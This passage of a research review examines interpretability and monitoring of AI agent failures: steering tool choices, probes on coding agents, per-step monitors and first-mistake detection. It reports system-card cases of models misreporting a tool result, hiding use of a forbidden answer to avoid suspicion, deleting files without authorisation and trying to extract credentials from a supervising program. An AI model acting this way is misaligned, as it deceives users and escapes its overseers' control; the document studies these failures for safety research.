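The hit rate covers only the decisions that changed. The target gain covers all 87 errors, but it subtracts changes from one wrong action to another. It can therefore be lower than the share of errors repaired, which was 38 out of 87, or 44%.

The effect of steering depended on the direction used, since the best of 59 random directions of the same strength had a target gain of only 0.023. But steering was not clearly better than a simpler correction that adjusts the final scores of the four actions without changing the internal states. The simpler correction produced 37 correct decisions and 21 moves to another wrong action, and the difference from steering could be due to chance.

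By the same standard, the steering result for the web agent measured changed behavior more than repair, because any action on the list counted as fixed. Wu and colleagues' success rate also measures changed behavior, since it records only whether the model names the chosen tool. In a separate test on 20 airline tasks, they replaced each tool the model named with the one its internal states pointed to. Across five models, task success changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

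### Correct decisions that steering breaks

An intervention that repairs errors can also damage correct decisions when its classifier mistakes them for errors. The table shows both effects for four models. The results for Phi-3.5-mini come from an earlier experiment that covered three kinds of error.

| Model | Moved to the right action | Moved to another wrong action | Hit rate | Correct decisions steered | Correct decisions broken |
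|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 14 | 0.73 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 27 | 0.58 | 50 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17 | 10 | 0.63 | 11 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 107 | 46 | 0.70 | 93 | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 of Phi-3.5's wrong decisions and broke 52 correct ones, a net gain of 55. Those 52 were more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to, and a stricter classifier threshold didn't bring the share below half. The net gain also leaves out 46 cases in which steering replaced one wrong action with another.

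Li and Li illustrate the three outcomes with requests about flights. In each case, steering makes the model ask a question instead of calling a flight-search tool:

- The user hasn't named a departure city, and the model was about to invent one. Asking is correct.
- The user wants the status of a flight, which no available tool can provide. The model should decline, so asking for the flight number is another error.
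- The user has given all the necessary details. The tool call was correct, and the question is unnecessary.

This run of Phi-3.5 broke more correct decisions than the other four, which broke as few as 16 with similar net gains. Some errors also do more harm than others, and none of these measures accounts for that. An unnecessary question wastes a little time, while a search with an invented departure city could lead to a useless booking.

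For the three models in the main experiment, Li and Li set the criteria for a repair before opening the test data. One criterion required the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate to lie entirely above 0.5. Only Qwen3-8B met all the criteria, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.85. The interval for Qwen3-4B was 0.46 to 0.70, which falls partly below the threshold. Accuracy alone would hardly have separated these two models, because steering produced a net gain of 40 correct decisions in one and 39 in the other.

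Even for Qwen3-8B, there is little evidence that steering is harmless. Steering broke none of the six correct decisions it was applied to, but with so few cases, the true rate of broken decisions could be as high as 39%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would require at least 59 such decisions with none broken.

### Readable but not steerable

Li and Li found that probes on layers 16 to 22 of Qwen2.5-7B detected one kind of error about equally well, with AUCs near 0.96. But the net gain from steering with directions from these layers varied from 13 to 46 correct decisions on validation data.

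In two other models, the researchers could not show that the chosen direction was responsible for the improvement. Steering Mistral 7B gave a net gain of 12 correct decisions, but random directions gave 29 on average and the opposite direction gave 19. In Llama 3.1 8B, as many as 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. Random changes can help because some of these models make so many errors without steering. Qwen3-8B, for example, chose the right action on only 39% of the test requests, so a random change had more errors to fix than correct decisions to break. A different way of finding the direction might still work in Mistral or Llama.

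Ke and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and steering at the level of neurons. Changing the neurons their detector relied on most had no more effect than changing control neurons. They steered the model successfully using directions calculated separately, from the difference between its internal states in correct and failed attempts.

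## A frontier model that misreported what a tool returned

An agent can call the right tool with the right arguments and still misreport the result to the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety and capability report from February, traces one such error to a conflict between two answers inside the model. This conflict closely resembles the one between memory and context in short prompts. It occurred in one of the strongest models of its time, whereas most of the evidence on web agents and tool calls comes from much smaller models.

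### How 492 became 491

Anthropic found the error through automated audits, in which another AI model puts Claude in many invented situations. When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, Opus 4.6 would sometimes tell the user that it had returned the expected one. In the case Anthropic analyzed, the prompt described a program and posed a math problem whose answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but the model said the tool had returned 491.

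So 491 was the right answer to the problem, but the agent misreported it as the tool's output. Anyone relying on the agent to check the tool would have concluded that the tool worked.

An initial analysis turned up features related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was misleading the user on purpose. The researchers drew an attribution graph to find out what had produced the number. According to the graph:

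1. The model worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91 became active there.
2. The tool returned 492, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 became active at the result.
3. When the model was about to write the number in its reply, attention carried information from both places to the current position. The tool result made 492 more likely, and the earlier calculation made 491 more likely.
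4. The earlier calculation had the stronger influence, so the model wrote 491.

Opus 4.6 had an answer before it needed one, as Pythia did with athletes' sports, but it had calculated the answer rather than recalled it.

Because contributions in an attribution graph add up, a simple equation can summarize the conflict:

logit(491) − logit(492) = Q − T + R

Q is how strongly the path from the question favors 491, T is how strongly the path from the tool result favors 492, and R covers everything else. Anthropic published a schematic version of the graph without these quantities, so it isn't clear whether the model favored 491 strongly or only slightly. If the difference was slight, a small change in wording might have produced an accurate report.

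The evidence is also weaker than in the Dallas example, where Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the graph by swapping features in the model itself. A comparable test here would suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and check whether the model then reports 492. Anthropic describes no such test, so the explanation depends mainly on the graph.

### Why features for deception became active

If the model had chosen 491 to mislead the user, deception features should have contributed to that choice. Instead, the graph traced the number back to the calculation. The deception features that Anthropic shows became active on the tokens after the number. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so this activity can't have caused the model to write 491.

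By that point, the context contained both the tool's actual result, 492, and the model's claim that the tool had returned 491, which is enough to show that the claim is false. Anthropic concludes that the model recognized the discrepancy after writing the number and then represented its own report as misleading.

Two other methods gave results that fit this conclusion. One was an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe an internal state in words. For example, given the state at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle describes a children's rhyme that is probably about a rabbit. For the token after 491, its descriptions referred to a deceptive response. For the other method, the researchers had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

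Neither result is conclusive. The oracle also described the model as giving "a subtly wrong answer", although 491 was the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic warns in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, that such descriptions may contain invented details. The researchers did not compare the simulated replies with replies to accurate reports, and a user might ask "are you sure?" after those too.

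A deception feature can also become active because the text contains something deceptive. When Anthropic used features like these to monitor the training of Mythos Preview, it had to filter out cases in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. The activity after 491 may therefore show only that the model registered a false statement, whether or not it intended one.

The graph explains why the model wrote 491, but it can't explain why the model left the error in place. If the model did represent its report as false, it could have corrected the number in the next sentence.

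The timing of features was different in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging another problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

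Anthropic found no concerning features when the model wrote the query, which suggests the query was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the interval. In its written reasoning, the model also stated its goal of finding an interval that looked "tight but not implausibly tight". This is much better evidence of intended deception, because the features were active during the act and the written reasoning was consistent with them.

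Training a model not to lie may do little to stop it from reporting a number from an earlier calculation instead of the tool's result. Making the model attend more strongly to the tool result, as EscapeGuard did with lists of tools, might work better, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

### A wrong answer that kept coming back

Anthropic found a similar conflict in Opus 4.6 during training and called it "answer thrashing". In one transcript, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. It correctly derived −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but then wrote that the answer was 48. It repeatedly noticed the mistake, corrected it and wrote 48 again. At one point it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later it suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, the model derived 24 again but gave the area as 48.

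The 48 came from an error in the training data. The problem was labeled with the wrong answer, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on mislabeled problems like this one. An attribution graph traced the 48 in the transcript back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. The activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem statement, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

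This explanation has better support than the one for the tool result. The wrong label is evidence from outside the model that the model had learned to answer 48, and the graph and the oracle are both consistent with that.

The transcript also shows a limit of written reasoning, because the model wrote down the correct answer several times and still replaced it with the memorized one.

Features for emotions were active too, which is why the case appears in the system card's assessment of model welfare. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, so on its own it would be a poor detector of answer thrashing. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic saw no distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary trial use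 and doesn't expect much of it outside training.

### Comparison with facts in short prompts

In both transcripts, as in the short prompts about misplaced landmarks, two sources favored different answers at the same point in the text.

| Case | Answer from memory or from reading the question | Answer from other text | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome | Paris (memorized) | Rome (stated in the prompt) | Either one |
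| Tool result | 491 (calculated) | 492 (returned by the tool) | 491 |
| Triangle problem | 48 (memorized) | 24 (derived in writing) | 48 |

The triangle problem is closer to factual recall, because the model had memorized 48 much as it had memorized "Paris". The tool case is more relevant to agents, but neither of its two numbers came from a stored fact. The model calculated one from the question and could have copied the other from the tool's output, so it would be misleading to say that memory overrode context.

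Both transcripts support the claim that the same kind of mechanism operates in short prompts and in agents. They don't show that the same components are involved, since Anthropic doesn't say which layers or attention heads carried the two answers. In both transcripts, the model gave the answer it had formed while reading the question. Paying more attention to later text would presumably have helped each time, but two transcripts can't establish a general tendency.

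It is also unknown how common the mechanism is. Researchers can repeat a conflict between memory and context with hundreds of facts and count the outcomes. Anthropic published one graph of a misreported tool result, and didn't report how often Opus 4.6 misreports results or how many of the other cases have the same cause. A graph this clear may be unusual, since many prompts yielded little insight for Lindsey and colleagues. The behavior has probably become less common. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the new model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

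Outside researchers can't repeat the internal analysis, because they have no access to Claude's weights or to the features that Anthropic extracted from it. But they could test one of its predictions. If the model makes false reports because it calculated an answer before the tool responded, it should make fewer of them when the problem is too hard to calculate in advance. Researchers could make a tool return slightly wrong results on problems of increasing difficulty and count how often the model reports the right answer instead. If the tool returns a random number, the model has nothing to calculate, so this kind of misreport should disappear.

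### Why a single number makes the case easier

The misreported result had nearly all the features that make short-answer experiments work. The accurate and false reports differ only in their last digit, so a single token determines which one the model gives. The researchers knew which token to examine, and they knew both possible answers because the tool's error was part of the test. Both sources were in the same context. The researchers could therefore use an attribution graph to explain the failure as a single choice, which is what these graphs are designed to do.

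This failure happened in an agent, but it is close to what Aghzal and colleagues call a surface-level failure. It meets the localizability assumption, and explaining it doesn't require comparing long runs that diverge. The method's success here is therefore compatible with their pessimism about trajectory-level failures.

Other false reports would be harder to analyze. Suppose an agent runs a set of software tests, two fail, and it tells the user that the code is ready. It might have misread the test results, decided that the two tests didn't matter, or misunderstood the task earlier on. No single token separates an accurate summary from a misleading one, because the agent could have written either in many ways.

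Still, an error in a single token can have large consequences, because an agent that misreads one number may base its next twenty actions on it. Tracing that number to its source would explain where the failure began, but only if someone had already identified which number mattered.

### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a different approach for behavior that spans multiple tokens. Its analysis of Mythos Preview covers destructive actions the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The examples came from employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the experiments used an early version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

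The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there repeatedly. They steered the model along various directions and counted how many continuations contained a destructive action. This measures how often the agent takes a type of action, which it can carry out in many ways, instead of the probability of one token. Bogdan and colleagues used similar resampling on mathematics problems.

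Some of the directions represented emotions. To find them, the researchers compared the model's internal states on stories about characters who felt different emotions. Others represented personality traits, and came from comparing the model's states on text from models that had instructions to act out different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

- Directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.
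- Directions for frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer.
- Directions for traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" also made it deliberate more and take fewer.

Anthropic had not expected the effect of positive emotions. It suggests that they push the model to act at once, while negative emotions make it stop and consider the risks. The researchers tried many directions and reported those that worked, which could exaggerate the effects. But they also found the same pattern without steering. The positive directions were more active, and the other two kinds less active, in the steps before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think.

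These results identify internal states that change the risk of a destructive action. They don't explain why the model deleted a particular file in a particular session, the way the graph explained why it wrote 491. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, they show the average effect of an intervention, which is one level below explaining a single outcome.

A second experiment shows why such explanations are difficult. A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials it needed. When the model said so, the user replied that it had done this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of the program that supervised it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

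When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model searched less, often refusing to continue because the task was unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but because the model never considered reading the memory and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, and further strengthening made it less common.

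Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. A little extra activity may make the model more likely to consider the action, while a lot may trigger a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature support this, since all were negative and intense, including "hateful" and "disgusted", but the similarity was weak, at no more than 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Whatever the explanation, the fact that a feature for risky code is active doesn't show whether it is promoting or suppressing the action. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, is "aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

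Anthropic also tried to find out how training had changed these behaviors. Its researchers cut transcripts just before different kinds of misconduct, then had two models continue them: the finished model and the version from before its final stages of training. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. The researchers struggled to trace these differences to particular features, partly because the effect of a feature often changed during training. In some cases, a text search of the training data for phrases or commands from the behavior was more useful, because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behavior.

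## Coding agents that work for dozens of steps

Coding is a convenient setting for studying long runs because researchers can run tests after every edit to see whether the agent is getting closer to a working program. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used such tests to study runs with a median length of 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens. They asked whether a linear probe can read from a model's internal states how well the program works now and how well it will work after edits the agent hasn't made yet.

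### Reading the state of the program

Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on tasks from two benchmarks, with up to ten attempts per task. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks that each require a fix or change to a real Python project. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The two models produced 22,714 runs in total.

After every edit, the researchers saved the program and checked four properties:

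- Well-formedness: the code parses or compiles.
- Full correctness: the code passes the benchmark's tests.
- Partial correctness: fewer tests fail than at the start of the task.
- Regression: at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

Each check gives a yes-or-no label, which applies to every token from one edit up to, but not including, the next. Tokens before the first edit get the label of the original program. The researchers recorded the residual stream at every fifth token the agent wrote, in five of the 40 layers, and trained a separate probe for each property and layer.

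They kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the data, so they never tested a probe on a task from its training set. They also retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUCs fell to about 0.50, which shows that the probes weren't flexible enough to fit any labels. The table gives the AUC for the real labels at the best layer.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
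|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Except for those predicting well-formedness, the probes did best in the middle layers, much like the probes for tool calls. They also worked on the other benchmark without retraining. Qwen's probe for full correctness scored up to 0.78 when trained on Pro and tested on Verified, and 0.77 in the other direction, compared with 0.83 on the benchmark it was trained on. For Laguna, the figures were 0.67 and 0.65, compared with 0.73.

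On Verified, the probes for well-formedness were close to guessing, since more than 92% of the programs parsed and there were few malformed ones to detect. On Pro, Laguna's probe scored 0.76 in the first layer, nearly as high as its best score of 0.78. At that layer, the probe may mostly detect the programming language, if code in some languages fails to compile more often. This would also explain why it didn't help on Verified, where all the tasks are in Python.

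### What the correctness probes may be reading

Silva and colleagues note that "decodability is not causality." They didn't change any internal states, so their results don't show that the agent uses the decoded information when it decides what to edit.

It is also unclear what information the probes pick up. The control with shuffled labels rules out one trivial explanation, but a probe could still succeed by detecting something much simpler than whether the code is correct. Silva and colleagues report no comparison with a predictor given only the text of the run or only the task.

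One simple clue is whether the agent has edited anything yet. Every task starts with code that fails some of the benchmark's tests, so the label for full correctness is always "no" before the first edit. Suppose that half of the recorded tokens come before the first edit, and that the code passes its tests at half of the remaining tokens. A rule that gives every token before the first edit one score and every later token a higher one would have an AUC of 0.83, even though it uses no information about whether the edit was right. These proportions are invented, and the clue may be weaker with the real ones. The same problem affects the labels for partial correctness and regression, because neither can be true of the original program.

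The agent's context may also contain the answer. Coding agents run tests themselves, and if a model has just read that all tests passed, its internal states could reflect that. The benchmark's tests may differ from the ones the agent ran, but the results should usually agree. A short program that finds the latest test result in the transcript would be a useful baseline.

Task difficulty is a third possibility, as it was for the tool-call probes. Splitting the data by task stops a probe from memorizing which tasks the agent solves, but the probe can still learn what difficult tasks look like. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) used features of the task to predict whether an agent would succeed, without seeing the run. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this method had an AUC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, or 0.786 when it used only the problem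 statement. These figures aren't directly comparable with the probes' scores, because they concern the final outcome rather than the state of the program at each token. Still, they show that a predictor can reach an AUC of about 0.8 on this benchmark without access to the agent's internal states.

### Predicting edits the agent has not made

More surprisingly, Silva and colleagues claim that the agent's state can be used to predict future labels. For each distance k, they trained a probe to predict the label in force at step t + k from the state at step t. They call the distance over which this works the agent's "latent programming horizon". To use the same positions for every k up to 50, they left out the last 50 steps of each run, which excluded shorter runs entirely.

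For full correctness in Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to 0.55 at k = 25 on Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. It then leveled off, reaching about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro at k = 50. The headline figure of 25 steps is therefore roughly where the curve flattens, not where prediction stops working.

However, predicting the label 25 steps ahead is not the same as predicting an edit. The median run contains only two edits, so the agent will often edit nothing between step t and step t + 25, and the "future" label will be the same as the current one. A stricter test would use only positions where the label changes between the two steps, but Silva and colleagues don't report one.

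The simpler clues could also produce a curve of this shape. Before the first edit, the current label is certain to be "no", but the agent may have fixed the code 25 steps later, so knowing that it hasn't edited anything helps less as k grows. Task difficulty doesn't change during a run, so it could account for the weak signal that remains at 50 steps. The agent may well plan its edits in advance, but these results could be explained without assuming that it does.

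Researchers could do a better test with the published runs, which include up to ten attempts at each task. They could compare attempts at the same task after the same number of edits and check whether the probe separates programs that pass from programs that fail.

### Good and bad attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues carried out a related test on the SWE-Bench Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had collected. They trained probes on the models' internal states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict whether the run would succeed, then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen.

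The Laguna data were precise enough to make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely, at least for the runs in the test. The researchers left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the result provides little evidence about the longest runs.

Probes could detect plenty of other information in the internal states. They identified which project the agent was working on almost perfectly and predicted the length of the text so far with an R² of up to 0.98. When the researchers pooled all tasks, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09, but within a task it was no better than guessing. The concern about simple clues is therefore more than hypothetical, because probes on these models can easily detect how far a run has progressed.

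The test doesn't refute the finding about program correctness, because it covers the final outcome rather than the current state of the code, and a typical run has barely begun after ten turns. Failure becomes easier to predict later in the run. In a separate set of SWE-agent runs by three Llama models, predictors based on the agent's visible behavior had a within-task AUC of 0.51 after one turn and 0.60 after ten. On complete Laguna and Qwen runs, such predictors reached 0.656.

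Stronger agents may be harder to monitor this way. Across 17 models, within-task AUC fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest model to below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, but the pattern is a reason not to expect results from small open models to hold for the best current agents.

### Steering an agent that thinks or acts too much

In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for trouble in the agent's behavior instead of its code. They labeled a step as overthinking if the agent kept reasoning about information it already had, overacting if it kept calling tools without taking in the results, and calibrated otherwise. Two directions in the residual stream separated overthinking and overacting steps from calibrated ones, with an AUC of about 0.9.

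This AUC measures how well the method recognizes an unproductive step, which is easier than predicting that a run will fail. Both behaviors also leave traces in the transcript, so a program that counts repeated tool calls might find many of the same steps.

But Sui and colleagues also intervened, as Silva and colleagues did not. When a state moved too far in either direction, they pulled it back. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method and give the formulas. They first measure how far the state h lies from its average μ along the two directions D, in units of the normal spread σ:

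z = D(h − μ)/σ

One version of the method, TACT-Cap, cuts off any value of z beyond a limit k. The other, TACT-Gate, moves it only part of the way:

z_new = z + λ(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, for example, a value of 3 becomes 2.5.

Sui and colleagues report that steering raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points for a Gemma model, and cut the number of steps needed by up to 26%. In the reconstruction, which also used Qwen3.5-27B, TACT-Cap raised the share from 55.0% to 62.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 28.1% to 32.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. TACT-Gate gained only about two points on each benchmark. The Terminal-Bench gains amount to four tasks for TACT-Cap and two for TACT-Gate, which could be chance.

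The best strength varied by task. Luan and colleagues tried five values of λ on four tasks. With the value that Sui and colleagues had recommended, the agent solved one task that it failed with every other value, but failed another that it solved with three of the others. When Luan and colleagues let an algorithm choose the strength at every step, using the probe's readings and the results of earlier tasks, the success rate with TACT-Cap rose to 65.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and 34.8% on Terminal-Bench.

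So internal states can help improve long runs, though nobody has shown that they can be used to tell which runs will fail. The gains don't prove that the two directions have the proposed meaning, because Luan and colleagues didn't compare them with random directions. In Li and Li's work, random directions sometimes corrected as many decisions as the chosen one.

### False alarms add up

A detector that checks every step has many opportunities to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of the steps in good runs, and that alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is:

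1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a detector has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% in a run of 52 steps and 63% in a run of 100, the limit that Silva and colleagues set for their agents. To stop only 1% of good 52-step runs by mistake, the detector could raise a false alarm on no more than about one step in 5,200.

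Real alarms are not independent, because consecutive steps share most of their context. If alarms cluster, fewer good runs will trigger one. At the extreme, a detector that flags either every step of a run or none would flag only 1% of good runs. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 41% to about 0.5% if alarms were independent, but would help much less if they cluster. Because a per-step error rate isn't enough to judge a monitor, researchers also need to report how many complete runs it would interrupt.

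They also need to consider what is lost when a run is interrupted. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded Laguna runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors that could stop a run after five turns. Stopping runs early solved more tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Their real early monitors had far lower AUCs.

### Finding the first mistake in the transcript

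The main alternative to reading internal states is to read what the agent wrote and did. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it can identify the step that went wrong.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called Traverse. It contains 1,423 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, totaling 44,341 steps. A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to something that is wrong given what it knows at the time and that leads away from any path to a solution. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run and agreed fairly well (Cohen's κ = 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

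The researchers then asked six large models to find the first mistake. For the runs that contained a mistake, the table shows how often each model named the exact step, or came within three steps of it.

| Model | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
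| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |

Software runs in the study averaged 28 steps, so naming the right step in a quarter of runs is far better than guessing, but too unreliable for automatic correction. Opus 4.6 did worst on software mainly because it reported no mistake in about two thirds of the runs that had one. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

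The models were not much better at detecting whether a run contained any mistake. On software runs, GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 69.9%. Flagging every run would score 67.5%, because 306 of the 600 runs contained a mistake. On computer-use runs, the best score was 88.2%, compared with 85.7% for flagging every run.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on labeled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the large models did. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts by an agent. On BixBench, a set of biology tasks, this raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%, although Scout's training had included no biology. The gain on Terminal-Bench was larger, from 81.8% to 90.2%, but Scout had trained on similar tasks.

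Even if we could always locate the first mistake, many failures would remain unexplained. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake. Mistakes also often do no lasting harm. In software engineering, agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, often because they noticed it when a test failed. A monitor that stopped every run at the first mistake would end many runs that would have succeeded.

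Simple rules take less computing than a language model and are easier to check. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, applied the rule-based tool TraceProbe to 2,500 runs on SWE-Bench Verified. One rule detects search loops, in which the agent searches or reads files at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Used alone to predict failure, the rule would have an AUC of only 0.575. Search loops were also twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, and Shu and colleagues treat such patterns mainly as signs that a task is difficult.

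TraceProbe can also compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task. The two runs typically began working on different functions about 20 steps before the failed run ended. This gives developers a good place to start looking for the cause, but the comparison requires a successful run, so they can't use it to anticipate failures on a new task.

Catching mistakes while the agent is still working is harder. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that the decisive error in a failed run came after a median of seven steps. A monitor reading the transcript live caught 18.2% of failures, or 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. It raised false alarms on 2–3% of the early portions of successful runs. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a more reliable warning sign in the transcript. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, but in those 15 the first flag came a median of 84% of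 the way through.

These figures can't be compared directly with the AUCs for probes because the runs and labels differ. A probe would be most useful when nothing in the transcript looks wrong, and Rahman and colleagues found that the final step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs. Their collection includes runs by open models such as Qwen and Kimi, so researchers could replay some of those runs, train a probe on the first-mistake labels and test whether it detects mistakes that Scout misses.

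## Testbeds built or proposed for realistic behavior

To judge an explanation of an agent's failure, researchers need cases in which they already know the cause. Short factual prompts easily provide such cases. Cases of realistic behavior with a known cause are much scarcer, and researchers disagree about how to get them.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behavior in a model's answers and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

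CHIVE works in four steps:

1. Sample: the model answers each prompt 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The others include tools or a developer's instructions.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Investigate: Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. The model answers each version 30 times, and a different model uses the fixed question to count how often the behavior occurs.
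4. Verify: a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and CHIVE keeps those that score at least 8 out of 10.

Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced Gemma's wrong answers from 26 of 30 to one. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was still 57%. A comment explaining what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. The investigator concluded that Gemma had relied on the usual meaning of "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic.

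Karvonen and colleagues grade predictions about the experiments rather than treating such explanations as ground truth. The explanations are often convincing, but a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete. Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs. A claim counts as true when the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by 50 percentage points or more, and as false when the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible too, since the investigator picked those edits as worth trying. After removing vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

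Two of the cases resemble failures from earlier sections. In one, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers, but did so in only 3 when the investigator replaced his name with a fictional one. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of Wilson overrode the request, much as a memorized "Paris" can override a prompt that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Changing the name can't rule out that the model was also reluctant to call a real person a fascist.

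In the other case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc" in a tool call. "xqc" was the default value of a parameter in an unrelated tool on the list, and when the investigator changed that default, Gemma stopped filling in the name. This suggests that Gemma had taken the name from the tool list rather than recalled it, though xqc is a famous streamer.

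### Predictions with and without access to internal states

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal states: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with a short description of each feature, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). Like an activation oracle, an NLA describes a state in words, but it doesn't need a question.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUC for the Gemma claims.

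| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
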